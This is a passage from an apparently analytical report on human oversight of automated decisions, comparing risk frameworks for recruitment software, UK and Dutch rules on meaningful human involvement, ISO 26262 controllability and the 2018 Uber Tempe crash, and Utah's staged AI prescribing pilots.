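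The framework gives errors that are hard to detect a higher consequence rating, so it calls for closer human review. But reviewers will often miss these errors too, which makes their review less useful. Closer review still makes sense if a specialist with more time or information can see what others miss. Otherwise, the deployer needs a different safeguard, such as an independent measurement, as with the vials.

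### A version based on performance metrics

Neither axis of the matrix requires an organisation to measure how often the AI is wrong. *Metrics Driven Human Oversight Framework for AI Systems* (Kandikatla, 2026) tries to address this for healthcare by basing the risk rating on test results. It assigns human-on-the-loop oversight to low risk, human-in-the-loop to medium risk and human-in-command to high risk, although one of its diagrams gives human-in-the-loop for high risk as well.

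The table shows the proposed thresholds and the results for a hypothetical program that screens for diabetic eye disease. Precision is the share of flagged people who have the disease. Recall is the share of people with the disease whom the program flags. The F1 score combines the two, and the AUC measures how well the program distinguishes people with the disease from those without it.

| Metric | Low risk | Medium risk | High risk | Eye-screening example |
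|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tasks completed | Above 95% | 85–94% | 80–85% | 90% |
| Accuracy | Above 90% | 80–89% | 75–80% | 94% |
| Precision | Above 90% | 80–89% | 75–80% | 80% |
| Recall | Above 90% | 80–89% | 75–80% | 89% |
| F1 score | Above 0.85 | 0.75–0.84 | 0.70–0.75 | 0.84 |
| AUC | Above 0.90 | 0.80–0.89 | 0.70–0.75 | 0.92 |

Measured error rates are an improvement on the matrix, and Kandikatla advises adapting the thresholds to the consequences of an error, such as a missed diagnosis.

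The same test results can justify any of the three degrees of oversight, depending on how the organisation combines the metrics and reads the risk bands. It may use the worst result, a key metric chosen in advance, an average, or any other method that it documents and justifies. Kandikatla uses the worst result and gets medium risk, so human experts review the program's output. If the clinic had chosen accuracy as its key metric, the risk would be low and people would only monitor the program. And because the medium and high bands both include 80%, a strict reader could place the program's precision in the high band, which would put a human in command.

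Kandikatla also mislabels the example's precision, recall and F1 score as low risk, although the thresholds make them medium. The error does not change the worst-case result, because the share of completed tasks is also medium. But it would lead a clinic that sensibly chose recall as its key metric to monitor the program when the thresholds require review.

A system with good metrics can still make harmful errors. A program with 91% recall would pass that threshold as low-risk while missing 9 of every 100 patients with the disease. Kandikatla addresses this by combining the metrics rating with the system's inherent risk, but gives no rule for combining them, and the conclusion allows an organisation to base oversight on either one alone. The reasoning is again circular, because Kandikatla supports the medium rating by writing that human oversight reduces the likelihood and severity of harm,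 then prescribes human oversight because the rating is medium.

Even with the right label, the clinic has to decide which outputs people will review. The percentages describe 1,000 cases, of which the program flags 200. Of these, 160 have the disease and 40 are false alarms. The program misses another 20 people who have it. Kandikatla describes experts who review the AI's output and validate flagged cases. If they review only the flagged cases, they can correct the false alarms but will not find the 20 missed patients. To find them, the experts would have to examine the other 800 cases, where only one in 40 has the disease.

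## Recruitment software assessed under four frameworks and compared with practice

Recruiters face the same problem as the eye-screening experts when software chooses which applicants they look at.

A hypothetical employer advertises a clerical job and receives 1,000 applications. Software scores each applicant's CV and written answers and ranks everyone by score. The top 200 go to a recruiter. The other 800 get a rejection email two days later unless the recruiter opens a file and moves the applicant up. The process is designed to be human-on-the-loop. A suitable applicant who is rejected loses the chance of a job, and the employer is unlikely to find out about the mistake.

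Privacy International's *Humanless Resources?* (2026) describes tests of two recruitment platforms, in which the same algorithm gave identical CVs different scores on different attempts. Generic CVs written by AI scored higher than CVs written by people, even though the AI versions lacked obvious information. The error rate depends on the product, so tests of two products can't establish a rate for the industry. But if scores vary like this, an applicant near the cut-off could pass on one attempt and fail on the next.

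### One scenario, four ratings

The table shows how each framework applies to the scenario. The Canadian row imagines that the employer is a federal department.

| Framework | Rating | Expected oversight | Assumption that decides the result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Singapore's matrix | High severity, high probability | Human-in-the-loop | Losing the chance of a job is a severe harm, and wrong rejections are common. |
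| Canada's impact score | Level I or II | No human has to make the decision | The department answers most other questions as the Knockri pilot did. |
| EU AI Act | High-risk | A competent person who can override or stop the software, with no set routine | The provider intends the software for recruitment. |
| Influence and consequence matrix | Medium-high or high | Human-in-the-loop or human-in-command | The recruiter's power to intervene does not lower the software's influence. |

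Singapore's result depends on how severe a rejection is considered to be. There are good reasons to rate the severity as high, because an applicant can't ignore a rejection the way an online shop's customer can ignore a bad recommendation, and if many employers use the same software, it may reject the same person at all of them. An employer might still argue that the harm is mild because applicants can apply elsewhere, which would make the scenario resemble the online shop. If the severity is rated as high and the employer shows that wrong rejections are rare, the scenario falls in the cell to which Singapore's regulator assigns no degree of oversight.

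Under Kandikatla and Radeljić's matrix, the software's influence is high because it alone determines the outcome for the 800 applicants whose files nobody opens. An assessor could rate the consequence as medium, as in the student example, or as high. With either rating, the matrix requires a person to decide on each applicant.

The EU AI Act lists recruitment among its high-risk uses. Scoring people's suitability for a job counts as profiling, so the software does not qualify for the exemption for minor tasks. The recruiter must be able to reverse any rejection, but the Act does not require anyone to read every file. The two-day window might therefore be enough if the recruiter has the time and information to use it.

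### How the Knockri hiring pilot scored

Canada's result is the surprising one, and a published assessment shows how it arises. The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat, which maintains the federal questionnaire, completed it for its own hiring pilot. The pilot used Knockri, a commercial platform, to interview about 350 candidates for administrative and executive jobs.

Candidates record spoken answers to set questions. The software transcribes each answer, identifies the work-related behaviours the candidate describes, and compares them with a list for that question. A candidate who mentions six of ten listed behaviours scores 60% on the question, and the overall score is the average across questions. The Secretariat estimated that interviewing 400 candidates in person would take more than 400 hours.

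The raw score was 33. The table breaks it down using the maximums in an older edition of the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's questionnaire, which appears to be the edition that applied.

| Risk area | Knockri's points | Maximum |
|---|---|---|
| Project | 0 | 27 |
| System | 0 | 0 |
| Algorithm | 3 | 6 |
| Type of decision | 1 | 7 |
| Impact | 13 | 42 |
| Data | 16 | 44 |
| Total | 33 | 126 |

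On this scale, 33 points is 26%, just inside Level II. But the pilot earned 37 of 46 mitigation points, the minimum needed to reach the 80% threshold. The resulting deduction lowered its score to 28, or 22%, which put it at Level I. With one fewer mitigation point, the pilot would have stayed at Level II and needed outside peer review.

Several of the Secretariat's answers are debatable. It answered "no" when asked whether the stakes were very high, whether the area was under intense public scrutiny, and whether the system made assessments that require judgment. The immigration department answered "yes" to the same three questions for its work-permit tools, which added 11 points. If the questions carried the same weight in both assessments, three "yes" answers would have raised Knockri's raw score to 44 and put the pilot at Level II even after the deduction. The Secretariat also answered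 that the system used no personal information as input, although the input was recordings of candidates' interview answers. Elsewhere in the assessment, it describes these recordings as personal information.

It rated the impact on people's economic interests as "little to no", partly because the number of job openings stays the same whichever method an employer uses to fill them. That is true for applicants as a group, but someone wrongly rejected still loses the job to another person. It also answered that the effects are reversible, on the grounds that human resources (HR) advisers would review every result. As with the work-permit tools, human review was used to justify a rating that does not require a human to make the decision.

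The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Privacy Impact Assessment Summary for Using Artificial Intelligence to Automate Candidate Evaluations* covers the same pilot and lists nine risks, including inaccurate assessments that lead to unfair outcomes, bias related to disability or cultural differences, and limited ways for candidates to seek redress. The Secretariat expected its safeguards to reduce the privacy risks to a low or acceptable level. But the raw score is supposed to measure risk before mitigation, so "little to no impact" in every category is hard to reconcile with that list, even though listing a risk does not prove that it is likely.

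Stricter answers about impact would not have required a human to make the decision. If the Secretariat had scored the maximum on every impact question and left its other answers unchanged, the raw score would have been 62, or 49%. That would have put the pilot at Level II, where a system may still reject people without human involvement. A department that also acknowledged high stakes might score above 50%, but a good mitigation score could lower that score again. The current questionnaire has different questions and a higher maximum, so the same pilot might score differently today.

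### If a recruiter reads every file

All four frameworks permit the software, but they differ on whether a person must decide on each rejection. Singapore's matrix and the influence and consequence matrix start with the harm to the applicant, and both can require a person to approve every rejection. The EU's lawmakers start with the type of use and let the provider and employer decide how people oversee the software day to day. In Canada's questionnaire, low scores on other questions can outweigh a serious effect on applicants.

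In a variant of this case with one fact changed, the software still ranks the 1,000 applicants but rejects nobody. A recruiter reads every file and makes each decision.

| Framework | Change in the rating | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Singapore's matrix | None | A wrong rejection does as much harm as before. |
| Canada's impact score | Little or none | The answer on full or partial automation may change, but it is one answer among many. |
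| EU AI Act | None | The software's purpose is still to rank applicants. |
| Influence and consequence matrix | Falls by one or two steps | The recruiter's own reading of the file counts as other evidence. |

It would be circular for an employer to argue that Singapore's rating should fall too because the recruiter makes wrong rejections less probable. If the rating stays the same, the employer's move from human-on-the-loop to human-in-the-loop closes the gap under Singapore's matrix.

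The rating clearly changes under only one of the four frameworks, the influence and consequence matrix. As with the physician who examines patients' eyes, the change is reasonable only if the recruiter forms an independent view of each applicant.

The Knockri pilot resembles this version of the scenario. The Secretariat planned for an HR adviser to review all candidates, whatever their scores, and treat the score as one of several inputs. This is more oversight than Level I requires. The privacy assessment describes the safeguard more loosely, as "audits or human intervention" by HR advisers, which could mean checking only some of the results.

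A ranked list also makes it easy to return to the original scenario. A recruiter who intends to read all 1,000 files may find enough good candidates among the first 200 and reject the rest without opening them, even though the employer's written procedure still describes a human-in-the-loop process.

### What UK employers did

This slippage seems to be common in the UK, where the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO) regulates data protection. The ICO's *Recruitment rewired* (2026) draws on evidence from more than 30 employers that spoke to it voluntarily between March 2025 and January 2026. The ICO looked at how they used automation to make or support hiring decisions and compared this with data protection law. It found that many were probably making solely automated decisions without the safeguards the law requires for such decisions.

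The employers generally described their tools as decision support, according to ICO's *Meaningful human involvement*, a chapter of the same report. They required hiring managers to look at candidates' scores, usually on a dashboard, and choose by hand who would advance. But they could not consistently show how they kept managers from relying too heavily on the scores when there were many applications. ICO frequently saw evidence that managers were unlikely to look at the scores or answers of low-scoring candidates.

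In one case study, the software labels each candidate red, amber or green, and the manager can read every candidate's answers. The manager is trained to review all the scores, but in practice concentrates on green candidates, may review some amber ones, and only glances at red ones before rejecting them. The ICO treats the rejections of red candidates as solely automated, even though a person clicks the button. A green candidate in the same round may get careful human attention, so one hiring process can contain both solely automated decisions and decisions that are not.

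The study was not an audit or investigation, and the employers that volunteered to talk to the ICO may not be typical. If they are more careful than most, the problem is worse elsewhere. The main finding is about human involvement, not accuracy, so it doesn't show how many rejected candidates were suitable. The ICO also cites a survey by Zinc, a background-checking platform, in which 37% of 1,000 UK HR and recruitment professionals reported automating rejections entirely.

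The four frameworks give different results for the red-labelled candidates. There is an oversight gap under the influence and consequence matrix, and under Singapore's matrix if the harm is severe and likely, because both expect a real decision about each person. Canada's rules would produce no gap at Level I. Under the EU AI Act, the manager has the power to override the score, but an employer that leaves managers no time to do so may be failing to give them the support that Article 26 requires.

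Employers can reasonably argue that a manager with 1,000 applications and no software would probably skim many of them too, even though the decisions would still be human. Software can apply the same criteria to everyone and doesn't tire. People the ICO surveyed generally accepted automated filtering of CVs and thought automation could make decisions fairer, although they were warier of tools that profile personality or behaviour. But software repeats its mistakes more consistently than a tired manager does, so if it misreads a certain kind of CV, it can reject every applicant who has one.

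### When human involvement is meaningful

UK law treats a decision differently depending on whether a person had a real part in it. According to Erskine-Fox's *Automated decision-making in a post-DUAA world*, the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 replaced Article 22 of the UK's data protection regulation with Articles 22A to 22D, which took effect on 5 February 2026 and do not apply retroactively. Under Article 22A, a decision is solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement in the taking of the decision".

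The ICO asks whether a person can really influence the decision before it takes effect, and has the authority, discretion and competence to change it. Involvement is not meaningful if the person applies the software's result without considering whether it is appropriate. Helping to design the tool does not count either, because that happens long before anyone decides about a particular applicant.

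In an ICO example that passes the test, software ranks candidates by their answers to interview questions. A recruiter reviews every score, profile and set of answers, can also consult information such as CVs, and then decides whether each person progresses. In the scenario with 1,000 applicants, the recruiter has the power to intervene in all 800 rejections, but any rejection made without the recruiter opening the file is solely automated.

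The rejection can still be legal. Employers can either involve a person meaningfully in the decision about each candidate or accept that the decision is automated and apply the safeguards in Article 22C. This choice does not depend on a risk rating. Inside Privacy's *UK ICO consults on draft automated decision making guidance* quotes the ICO as saying that the new law moves from "a prohibition with exceptions to a right of challenge with safeguards". Applicants are worst off when an employer wrongly believes it has human review, because they get neither the review nor the safeguards.

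The ICO's detailed guidance on the new articles, *Automated decision-making, including profiling* (2026), is a draft. The ICO consulted on it from 31 March to 29 May and does not appear to have published a final version by early December.

The EU has kept its right not to be subject to solely automated decisions. In July 2025 the Dutch data protection authority, Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens, issued guidance on what makes human intervention meaningful. Digital Policy Alert's *Dutch Data Protection Authority released whitepaper on meaningful human intervention* (2025) summarises its four parts:

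- The people who assess cases consider all relevant factors, including ones that the algorithm leaves out, and understand the AI well enough to judge its results.
- The screen presents data clearly and in context, and helps to prevent automation bias.
- Assessors intervene at a suitable point, have a manageable workload, and have genuine authority to override the result.
- The organisation documents its policy, trains its assessors, and monitors measures such as the override rate.

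Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens' *Better decision-making with AI* (2025) presents its guidance as practical help. It does not settle when a result counts as a "decision" or when a decision affects someone significantly.

The Dutch criteria put more weight than the ICO's short test on what the assessor knows beyond the software's output. The consultation draft *Meaningful Human Intervention* (Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens, 2025) warns that a decision may still count as solely automated if assessors have no room to consider further information. In its example, an assessor interviews a job applicant and doubts their leadership qualities, but the software has given the applicant a nine for leadership based on the cover letter. A precise score is easier to defend than an impression from an interview, so the assessor may accept the score even with full authority to disagree.

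The European Data Protection Board, which brings together the EU's data protection authorities, has chosen automated decisions in recruitment as the topic of its coordinated enforcement in 2027, according to Privacy Track's *Automated Recruitment* (2026).

### Records that would reveal a gap

An employer can tell which kind of process it has from three sorts of record, starting with the time recruiters spend on each file. Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens sets no minimum in its draft, because the time needed depends on the decision, but it considers involvement less meaningful the less time an assessor has. If the recruiter in the scenario has eight hours for the 800 low-ranked applicants, the average is 36 seconds each. But the recruiter might spend 12 minutes on each of 40 files and never open the other 760, so the employer should also record the share of files that recruiters open.

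The override rate is the next record to check. If the recruiter opens 40 of the 800 low-ranked, rejected files and moves four applicants up, the rate is 10% of the files opened but 0.5% of all rejections, so the employer needs to know which figure it has. Neither figure shows how many suitable applicants remain among the 760 unopened files. Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens treats the rate as a starting point for further investigation.

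The employer could pick 100 of the unopened files at random and have an experienced recruiter judge them without seeing the scores. If that recruiter would have advanced five, the estimate is 38 suitable applicants among all 760, with a plausible range of about 17 to 85. The original recruiter would then have rescued about 4 of 42 suitable applicants. This share, roughly one in ten, estimates *d*, the share of errors that a reviewer stops in time, though it treats the second recruiter's judgment as correct.

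The employer could build a similar check into everyday work. In its draft, Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens suggests that assessors also review random cases that the algorithm did not select. Here, the recruiter might receive 20 low-ranked files mixed into the top 200, with the scores hidden. If the recruiter advances the low-ranked applicants about as often as the others, the ranking adds little. Like the EDPS, the authority suggests planting errors, and it recommends having assessors decide some cases before they see the algorithm's result.

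Finally, the employer needs evidence that recruiters can depart from the ranking in practice. A policy giving them that authority is a start, but the employer should also check what an override involves. In the scenario, a rejection takes no action, while moving someone up might require a written reason and a manager's approval. Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens gives the example of a manager who sees that a performance alert concerns the wrong employee but has never been shown how to change the record. Useful evidence includes how many overrides managers later reversed and whether recruiters have speed targets that discourage overrides.

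Keeping these records can discourage overrides. The handbook for Poland's algorithm for job seekers stated that the system recorded every change, and a trainer warned advisers that the ministry would check and they would have to explain themselves. Advisers rarely departed from the algorithm's result. An employer can reduce this effect by reviewing a sample of both the rankings that recruiters accepted and those they overrode, so that recruiters do not avoid scrutiny simply by agreeing with the software.

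## Driving automation and the driver's ability to intervene

A driver whose car suddenly steers towards a barrier has a second or two to react, whereas a recruiter who doubts a ranking can spend another ten minutes on the file. Carmakers therefore have to estimate whether drivers will manage to step in. Their main standard for this is ISO 26262, which covers faults in the electrical and electronic systems of road vehicles. Its hazard rating includes controllability, roughly the share of drivers who could avoid the harm. Engineers must therefore put a figure on a person's ability to act, which the label "human-on-the-loop" presupposes.

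### How ISO 26262 rates a hazard

Engineers start with a malfunction, such as unwanted steering, and a driving situation, such as a motorway at full speed. They then choose a class for each of severity, exposure and controllability. The table follows the standard's definitions as reproduced in *Functional Safety Assessment Of a Generic Automated Lane Centering System* (Brewer, Becker and colleagues, 2018), a study for the US road safety regulator.

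| Class | Severity (S) | Exposure (E) | Controllability (C) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | No injuries | Incredible | Controllable in general |
| 1 | Light and moderate injuries | Very low probability | Simply controllable |
| 2 | Severe injuries, survival probable | Low probability | Normally controllable |
| 3 | Fatal injuries, or survival uncertain | Medium probability | Difficult to control or uncontrollable |
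| 4 | – | High probability | – |

Exposure is the probability that the car is in a situation where the malfunction would be dangerous. It is not the probability of the malfunction itself, which engineers may not know at this stage.

Under ISO 26262's guidance on controllability, a hazard belongs in C1 if at least 99% of drivers or other road users can usually avoid the harm, C2 if at least 90% can, and C3 if fewer than 90% can, according to Electronic Design's *Understanding ISO 26262 ASILs*.

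The three classes together give an Automotive Safety Integrity Level from A to D, with D the strictest. *On the Application of ISO 26262 in Control Design for Automated Vehicles* (2018) gives the shortcut of adding up the class numbers. A total of 10 means D, 9 means C, 8 means B and 7 means A, while ordinary quality management is enough for anything lower. Among the examples in *Estimating the Brittleness of AI* (2020), an airbag that inflates for no reason is rated D, failed brake lights are rated B, and the loss of both rear lights is rated A.

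Suppose a fault makes a lane-centring system pull the car towards the next lane on a motorway. The crash could be fatal, so severity is S3, and people drive on motorways very often, so exposure is E4. With those two ratings set, the level depends only on how well drivers can intervene.

| Drivers who would correct the steering in time | Class | Total | Integrity level |
|---|---|---|---|
| 995 of 1,000 | C1 | 3 + 4 + 1 = 8 | B |
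| 950 of 1,000 | C2 | 3 + 4 + 2 = 9 | C |
| 700 of 1,000 | C3 | 3 + 4 + 3 = 10 | D |

The integrity level determines how rigorously the manufacturer has to develop and test the electronics. ISO 26262 sets stricter requirements for the electronics when the driver can't be relied on, whereas the AI frameworks usually require more human oversight when the risk is high. Including the driver in the rating avoids the circularity of the influence and consequence matrix, because nobody uses the rating to decide whether the car needs a driver.

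Controllability is close to *d*, the probability that a reviewer stops an error in time, but its classes are coarse. A hazard still counts as "normally controllable" if one driver in ten fails to avoid a fatal crash. *Deriving a representative variant for the functional safety development* (2020) notes that different raters classify the same hazard differently, and that the same rater may classify it differently on different occasions. It gives this as a reason to choose the more pessimistic class.

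### What the SAE levels describe

Most discussions of automated cars use a different scale, from the engineering association SAE International. It describes how the driving is divided between the system and the person.

| SAE level | What the system does | What the person does |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Warns or helps briefly, at most | Drives |
| 1 | Steers or controls speed | Does the rest and watches the road |
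| 2 | Steers and controls speed | Watches the road and takes over at any moment |
| 3 | Drives by itself under set conditions | May look away, but must take over when asked |
| 4 | Drives by itself under set conditions and reaches safety if something fails | Nothing, under those conditions |
| 5 | Drives by itself everywhere | Nothing |

These levels don't measure risk. A Level 4 shuttle crossing a car park at walking pace can do far less damage than a Level 2 car at 130 km/h. The levels also don't show whether people actually perform the role each level assigns them.

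Brewer and colleagues rated Level 2 lane centring twice, once for an engaged driver and once for a disengaged one. They treated inattention as misuse that a manufacturer should foresee, and concluded that it can raise the integrity level. A disengaged driver may not have noticed a slippery road or a cyclist while the automation was handling the situation, and may not know which functions have just switched off. For Levels 4 and 5, they assumed C3 because such a car may have no steering wheel or pedals. *On the Application of ISO 26262 in Control Design for Automated Vehicles* gives C3 as the expected rating from Level 3 upwards.

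### The Tempe crash

On the night of 18 March 2018, a Volvo test car run by Uber's Advanced Technologies Group killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. Uber's experimental driving system was intended to reach Level 4 on mapped routes. Until it did, an operator in the driver's seat had to watch the road and take over in an emergency, much as a Level 2 driver must.

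The US National Transportation Safety Board's investigation report, *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), reconstructs the last seconds before the collision from the car's data.

| Seconds before impact | What happened |
|---|---|
| 5.6 | Radar detected the woman, and the system classified her as a vehicle. The car was travelling at 71 km/h. |
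| 5.2 to 2.6 | The classification switched between "vehicle" and "other", then became "bicycle". |
| 1.5 | The system classified her as "other", partly in the car's lane, and planned to steer around her. |
| 1.2 | It classified her as a bicycle directly ahead and recognised an emergency. A one-second pause on braking began. |
| 0.2 | The pause ended. An alert sounded as the system began a gradual slowdown. |
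| 0.02 | The operator turned the wheel. The car was travelling at 63 km/h. |

The software discarded an object's earlier positions whenever the classification changed, so it kept losing the evidence that she was crossing. It also did not account for pedestrians who cross away from a crosswalk. Uber had added the one-second pause because false alarms could cause violent, needless braking. The operator was supposed to deal with any real emergency during the pause, but the car gave no alert when the pause began. Afterwards, the system would brake hard only if that could prevent the crash, not to make the impact less severe.

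The operator was looking down when the emergency began. She had looked down about six seconds before the impact and looked up about one second before it. Her phone, which she had put at the bottom of the centre console, was streaming a television show throughout the trip. While the car was moving on public roads, she spent 34% of the time looking towards the bottom of the console, once for 26.5 seconds without a break.

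NTSB found that the car came out of a curve 3.9 seconds before the impact, with the woman in plain view, and needed 2.1 seconds to stop under full braking. Allowing for uncertainty about when a driver would first have noticed her, it estimated that an attentive operator would have had two to four seconds to see her and react, which was probably enough to avoid the crash or make it less severe.

The National Transportation Safety Board named the operator's failure to watch the road as the probable cause of Uber's fatal 2018 crash in Tempe, Arizona, but also held that the company's poor safety culture had contributed. Uber had cameras pointed at its operators but rarely reviewed the video, even though it had caught 18 of them breaking its phone rule between April 2017 and February 2018. About five months before the crash, it cut the crew from two people to one, which allowed it to run more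 cars. It had also switched off Volvo's own emergency braking while its system was driving, because the two sets of radar could interfere with each other. In Volvo's simulations, which assumed ideal sensors, that braking avoided the collision in 17 of 20 variations and cut the impact speed to below 16 km/h in the other three.

The NTSB called the operator's long distraction a typical effect of automation complacency, the tendency to monitor a system less closely because it rarely fails. The operator had completed this route 73 times in autonomous mode. Studies in other industries have found that people are worse at detecting failures when failures are rare, so making a system more reliable can make human oversight of it less effective.

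Uber expected its operators to keep their hands above the wheel and a foot above the brake. The camera footage would have shown the oversight gap. If an emergency is equally likely at any moment, and an operator can respond only while looking at the road, one who looks down 34% of the time can handle at most 66% of emergencies. This estimate is crude, because a driver can recover from a brief glance and controllability concerns drivers in general rather than a single operator, but it is far below the 90% needed for a C2 controllability rating.

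ISO 26262 would not have caught every problem in Tempe, even if Uber had applied it to the whole system. The standard, *Road vehicles — Functional safety* (2018), is for production vehicles and covers malfunctions, not nominal performance. Uber's software mostly worked as its engineers had designed it, but the design was inadequate. A companion standard, ISO 21448, covers that kind of hazard.

### How long a person needs

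Researchers measure takeover time from a request or hazard until the driver brakes, steers or presses a button to take control. Zhang, de Winter and colleagues (2019), in *Determinants of take-over time from automated driving*, combined results from 129 experiments, which had 4,556 participants in total. The average takeover time was 2.72 seconds, but the means for different groups and conditions ranged from 0.69 to 19.79 seconds. In urgent situations the average was 2.25 seconds.

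Adding that figure to the 2.1 seconds of braking gives about 4.4 seconds. The alert in Tempe would have had to sound that long before the impact for a distracted operator to stop the car, but it sounded 0.2 seconds before. Even an alert at the moment the system recognised the emergency would have come more than three seconds too late for a full stop, so only an operator who was already watching could have made up for the software's mistake.

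The experiments also compared pairs of conditions.

| Condition | Average change in takeover time |
|---|---|
| Holding a phone or other device | 1.33 seconds slower |
| Eyes closed beforehand, compared with staying alert | 1.19 seconds slower |
| Alert by sound, compared with a visual alert only | 1.41 seconds faster |
| Second takeover, compared with the first | 1.00 second faster |

The results for closed eyes and for sound come from five or fewer studies each. Nearly all the experiments used driving simulators, where participants face no real danger and may expect something to happen. The effect of practice suggests that a driver who has gone months without a takeover could be slower than the averages. However, *Towards Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transitions* (Liang, Calvert and van Lint, 2025) calculated an average of only 1.14 seconds from takeovers that four manufacturers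 had reported. If these were mostly trained test drivers, the figure is weak evidence about the public.

The average reaction time is also the wrong basis for a deadline, because some drivers take much longer. Liang and colleagues warn that a time budget based on the mean could endanger these drivers. In one study they cite, older drivers who had been reading took an average of 4.33 seconds to first move the wheel or a pedal, with a standard deviation of 1.84 seconds. If their times follow a log-normal curve, which has a long tail of slow responses, 90% of them would react within about 6.7 seconds and 99% within about 10.3. The 90% threshold separates C3 from C2, and the 99% threshold separates C2 from C1. Drivers would still need more time after this first movement to complete the manoeuvre.

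Many experiments give drivers 7 seconds to take over, which Liang and colleagues think may be too short. Recommendations in the studies they compare range from 5 to 15 seconds, depending on the speed, the situation and what the researchers counted as a good takeover. More time is not always better, because drivers may mistake a very early request for a false alarm and ignore it.

Sensor range also limits how much warning a car can give. At 130 km/h, a car covers 361 metres in ten seconds. The long-range radar on the Tempe car reached 180 metres, which a car at that speed covers in five seconds. A car can give ten seconds' notice of a motorway exit on its map, but often not of an obstacle on the road.

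### Supervised cars, handovers and driverless taxis

With Level 2 assistance, the driver remains responsible and must supervise constantly. UN Regulation No. 171, which took effect in September 2024 and applies in many countries outside the United States, requires the system to monitor whether the driver is engaged and to escalate its warnings if not. After a fatal Level 2 crash in Florida in 2016, the NTSB asked six manufacturers for better ways of sensing engagement. Such monitoring would probably have exposed the Tempe operator's behaviour early on. It is less reliable for showing that a driver could intervene, since someone can face the road while thinking about something else.

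Level 3 cars let the driver look away and later hand control back to the driver. Under UN Regulation No. 157, on automated lane keeping, a car must stop safely if the driver doesn't respond to a takeover request, and it normally can't begin that stop until at least ten seconds after the request. Ten seconds is close to the 99% estimate for the older drivers who had been reading. More importantly, the car keeps driving in the meantime and can stop itself if nobody responds. It also has to deal with sudden obstacles by itself, because a handover would take too long.

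Driverless taxis still get help from people at a distance. Waymo, which runs them in several American cities, explained in 2024 that a car in a confusing situation, such as a blocked road, can ask remote staff for advice. The staff might suggest a route around the obstruction, but the car still controls its own movements. This works for problems that can wait while someone looks at the camera images, but it can't protect a pedestrian whom the car recognises only a second before impact.

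For cars without a driver, *Re-imagining ISO 26262 in the Age of Autonomous Vehicles* (Shinde, Hajieghrary et al., 2026) proposes replacing controllability with "transferability", a rating of the car's own ability to reach a safe state before a fault causes harm. The rating has four classes, from T0 for a seamless backup to T3 for no workable fallback. A developer would have to report how often the fallback succeeds under stated conditions, with a confidence interval, and assign the class from the lower end of that interval, so 20 successful tests in a row would not be enough for a good rating.

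Shinde and colleagues also compare the fallback that engineers designed with the fallback that test results support in a particular place. A truck might have a reliable system for pulling over, but on a road with a blocked shoulder it can only stop in its lane. This difference is the machine's equivalent of an oversight gap. The proposal does not set the pass marks for each class. Three of its six authors work for Torc Robotics, a self-driving truck company owned by Daimler Truck. ISO now lists the 2018 edition of the relevant part of the standard as due for revision, but Shinde and colleagues offer their method only as a supplement for standards bodies to consider.

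### Whether a person should stay in the moment-to-moment loop

The evidence on attention is a good reason to remove the person from split-second decisions. The NTSB found that research consistently shows people are very poor at monitoring automation for failures. Training did not solve the problem in Tempe, where the operator had completed a course of at least three weeks. Relying on a human can also make the machine less safe. Uber's one-second pause on braking left the operator to handle any real emergency. Uber's engineers would have found the pause much harder to justify if they had assumed that nobody would intervene.

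But a fallback helps only if something triggers it. In Tempe, no sensor or computer reported a fault. The software misread the scene for more than four seconds, and a fallback that depended on the same software would have started just as late. An attentive person would probably have seen a woman with a bicycle. People can recognise dangers that the engineers did not plan for, so experimental systems need them most. Stopping can also be dangerous if the only place to stop is a live traffic lane.

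After the crash, Uber strengthened both the human and the technical safeguards. It put a second person back in each car and installed cameras that alert the operator and inform a supervisor when the operator looks away for several seconds. It kept Volvo's emergency braking on, removed the one-second pause and limited tests to 40 km/h. It also changed how the software tracks pedestrians. In Uber's own simulation of the crash, the new software began to brake more than four seconds before the original moment of impact, which is earlier than most drivers in the takeover studies could have braked.

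Keeping a person at the wheel is therefore sensible while a system is unproven, provided the company measures the person's attention and does not use their presence to justify weakening other safeguards. Before removing that person, a developer should have to show that an independent backup can catch what the main system misses, on the roads where the car will drive. People can then concentrate on decisions that allow more time, such as whether the cars should run in heavy rain and when to take a faulty version off the road.

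## Utah's AI prescribing pilots and oversight reduced in stages

Utah is testing a way to withdraw human reviewers gradually. In two of its pilots, physicians at first check every prescription an AI system issues, then check fewer as the system builds up a record. The pilots run in a regulatory sandbox, a programme in which the state temporarily sets aside particular rules for one company. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy negotiates each agreement, and the state agency that regulates the field must sign it.

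### New prescriptions for acne

One year-long pilot began on 5 October 2026. Adults with acne send Nolla Health's app photographs of their face and some medical information, and its AI chooses from a short list of creams and gels, including tretinoin, clindamycin and azelaic acid. *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions* (Bruce, 2026) reports that the service starts at $4.99 a month and has three stages of physician review, but the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Frequently Asked Questions* describes the stages differently.

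| Stage | Press reports at the launch | The state's description |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | A physician approves every prescription for the first 100 patients. | Two independent physicians approve every prescription. |
| 2 | The AI prescribes by itself, and a physician reviews its decisions afterwards, every day, up to the 500th patient. | Physicians review decisions afterwards, every week. |
| 3 | A physician checks a sample every week. | Physicians audit at least 10% of prescriptions every month. |

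Utah lets the pilot leave the first stage only if the AI and the physicians agree at least 95% of the time over hundreds of cases and the AI misses no "hard stops", which are rules that block a patient or pass the case to a person. Hard stops cover patients who are under 18, pregnant or breastfeeding, or who have severe acne. Nolla must follow the safety protocol attached to the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy* (2026), which the parties can amend in writing, so the stages could change again.

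The first stage is human-in-the-loop. In the later stages no physician sees a prescription before it reaches the pharmacy, which is closer to human-out-of-the-loop. A physician who finds a mistake the next day can still tell the patient to stop using the cream.

### Renewals of existing prescriptions

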